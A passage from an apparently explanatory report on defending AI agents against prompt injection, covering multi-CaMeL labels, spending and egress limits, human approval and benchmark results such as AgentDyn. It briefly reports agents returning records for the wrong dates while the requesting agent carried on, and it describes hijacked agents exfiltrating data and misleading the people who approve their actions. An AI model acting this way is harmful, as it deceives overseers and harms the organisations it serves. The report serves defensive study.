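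The multi-CaMeL defence splits each request into two fields, one for the instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and one for the content and the recipient's name. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction field. The sender's interpreter does not allow anything that came from a tool into that field, and the labels travel with the data.

Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, which may only mean that GPT-5.5 could resist the attacks in this benchmark.

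In a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent that could not find records for the requested dates returned records for other dates, and the requesting agent carried on without noticing.

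All these agents belonged to one hierarchy with one set of rules. If the hospital received a request from the supplier's agent, it could not check whether the supplier's interpreter had kept untrusted text out of the instruction field. The hospital could safely treat the entire message as data, but its agent could then act on the supplier's legitimate instructions only if the officer's request had already allowed for them.

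### Narrow permissions and network limits

An organisation can also limit what an agent can do without changing how it handles text. Suppose a hijacked agent would spend $40,000 and 1% of attacks get past its filter, so the expected loss is $400 per attack. If an adaptive attacker raises the success rate to 28%, the expected loss rises to $11,200. A spending limit of $5,000 reduces these losses to $50 and $1,400. The limit divides the loss by eight in both cases because its effect does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. Short-lived credentials similarly limit how long a thief can use a stolen token.

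Egress control limits which outside systems a program can contact, which makes it harder to send data out. An email agent, for example, might be allowed to write only to approved recipients. The Frontier Model Forum describes another version, in which software stops an agent from automatically opening any web address that is not already publicly indexed. An address that an attacker invents to carry stolen data would not be indexed. Some developers also let agents browse while logged out, so that there are no credentials for a hostile page to misuse.

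Real incidents support these controls, although none was a controlled test. The stolen Drift email tokens had limited scope, which kept the thief out of most mailboxes. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service they were permitted to use, so egress control also has to cover whatever the permitted services can reach.

### Approval by a person

Some actions, such as deleting records or paying a new account, are too serious to leave to automatic rules alone. The obvious safeguard is to require a person's approval first. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether approvals that users click through without reading create only an illusion of oversight. It treats the effect of fatigue as an open question and gives no figures.

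Suppose the hospital's agent makes 200 payments a day. If a person takes two minutes to check each one, the checks take almost seven hours. If only three payments a day go to new or changed accounts, the person could spend ten minutes calling each of those suppliers and finish in half an hour. CaMeL's labels make this selection possible, because ordinary software can use them to identify account numbers that came from outside.

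The wording of the approval request matters too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that an attacker can target the person who gives approval. A hijacked agent could write a convincing explanation for the new account. It would be safer for ordinary software to show the old and new account numbers side by side, along with the source of the change.

### What needs a partner's help

The two-field format would work between companies only if both sides adopted it and the recipient had reason to trust the sender's labels. A signature would not be enough, so the companies would need an outside audit or a contract that made the sender liable for false labels.

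Joint testing already takes place between AI developers. After Gray Swan's contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes. They also published the test software and 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. This helps developers train their next models, but a hospital and a particular supplier would still have to test their agents together to find out what would happen when the two agents dealt with each other.

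Sharing incident reports helps when each victim has only part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. A report is most useful to other organisations if it includes indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's network addresses. Companies may hesitate to publish such details if they fear lawsuits, so they will probably have to share some of them confidentially.

Revocation also requires cooperation from partners. The hospital can cancel a hijacked agent's credentials on its own systems at once, but its suppliers may still carry out orders the agent has already placed. Both sides therefore have to adopt a standard for revocation notices and decide in advance what a notice should stop.

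### Who can act against each threat

The table includes safeguards from incidents and experiments discussed earlier.

| Threat class | Defence | Who must act | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by outside text | Data-flow rules and narrow permissions, with filters as an extra | Deployer alone | Fairly good: several benchmarks and some adaptive attacks, but little from live use |
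| Spread between organisations | Sandboxes and approved lists of tools | Deployer alone | Moderate: laboratory tests of sandboxes |
| Spread between organisations | Separate fields for instructions and data | Both sides | Limited: tested only within one hierarchy |
| False or excessive authority | Narrow, short-lived tokens | Deployer and whoever issues the tokens | Moderate: real breaches, but no controlled comparison |
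| False or excessive authority | Revocation notices | All partners | Weak: standards, but no measured results |
| Conflicts of interest | Price limits enforced outside the model | Deployer alone | Weak: follows from how leaks occur, but not tested directly |
| Conflicts of interest | Penalties for dishonest sellers | Marketplace operator | Weak: proposals and simulations |
| Intrusions nobody ordered | Egress control and review of risky actions | Whoever runs the agent | Moderate: real failures and developers' own later tests |
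| Attacks run with agents | Rapid patching and firewalls | Software maker and possible victim | Good for known flaws: real campaigns |

With a price limit outside the model, ordinary software rejects any deal above the hospital's maximum. The agent then does not need to know the maximum, so it cannot reveal the figure in conversation.

The hospital can do something about every class of threat by itself, but its protection is least complete when another organisation runs the agent that causes the harm. The hospital cannot put that agent in a sandbox, so it has to rely on protecting its own systems.

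### Official and industry guidance

The five countries' security agencies and the AI developers recommend many of the same controls but disagree about how far to trust agents. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed at all before giving it to an agent.

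The Frontier Model Forum sets no such limit. Its brief advises organisations to weigh security against usability, and accepts that skilled users with a higher tolerance for risk may use agents for sensitive work. This difference reflects the groups' roles, since the agencies protect government networks and critical infrastructure, while the Forum's members develop and sell AI.

Both documents recommend least privilege, several layers of defence and human approval for serious actions. The agencies are more specific about approval. They say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed, and that a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also say that agents should not have write access to the logs that record their actions.

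The Forum is clearer about who should apply each defence. It assigns training models to resist prompt injections mainly to developers, and sandboxes, access limits and monitoring to the organisations that deploy agents. It also gives a role to merchants and websites, which may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has. The agencies address their advice to developers, vendors and operators, and say less about the websites that agents visit.

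Both documents have weaknesses. The agencies list dozens of practices without ranking them, so prompt-injection filters appear alongside least privilege even though adaptive attacks have beaten most filters. In its June 2026 brief, the Forum writes that CaMeL always tracks where each piece of data came from, but four months later Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this information can be lost between agents. Neither document explains how a revocation should reach partner companies, though the agencies urge organisations to share information about threats.

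### Do strict limits remove what makes agents useful?

An agent that follows a fixed plan may be little better than a script. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. It contains 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that an agent cannot plan completely in advance. For example, a shop may ask the agent to log in with a code that arrives by email. The table shows results for an agent running GPT-4o, tested with a standard set of attacks.

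| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 27% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI filter | 0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between the completion rates mean little. CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score is uninformative because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit. MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, had the best balance of task completion and security. It completed 55% of the tasks and followed 9% of the attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacker defeated the same defence 96% of the time.

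*AgentDyn* is a deliberately hard test because every task requires the agent to change its plan, compared with only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Finding gloves during a shortage is a task of this kind, while paying a known supplier's invoice follows much the same steps each time. Nobody has measured what share of a typical company's tasks require changes of plan, and an organisation's loss depends heavily on that share.

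The hospital can also divide the work between two agents. One could search the web, compare suppliers and draft an order, with no access to payments or patient records. The other, under strict rules, could pay for orders that an officer had approved. The first agent might still recommend a bad supplier because of something it had read, but it could not spend money. The hospital would keep much of the benefit of a flexible agent, because most of the planning happens before payment.

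This defence does not work when outside text has to trigger a serious action immediately. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to a calendar. A mistaken calendar entry is easy to correct, but a hospital's agent might follow the same pattern when it reads a supplier's recall notice and cancels every affected order. Nobody has yet worked out in general which tasks of this kind an organisation can make secure.
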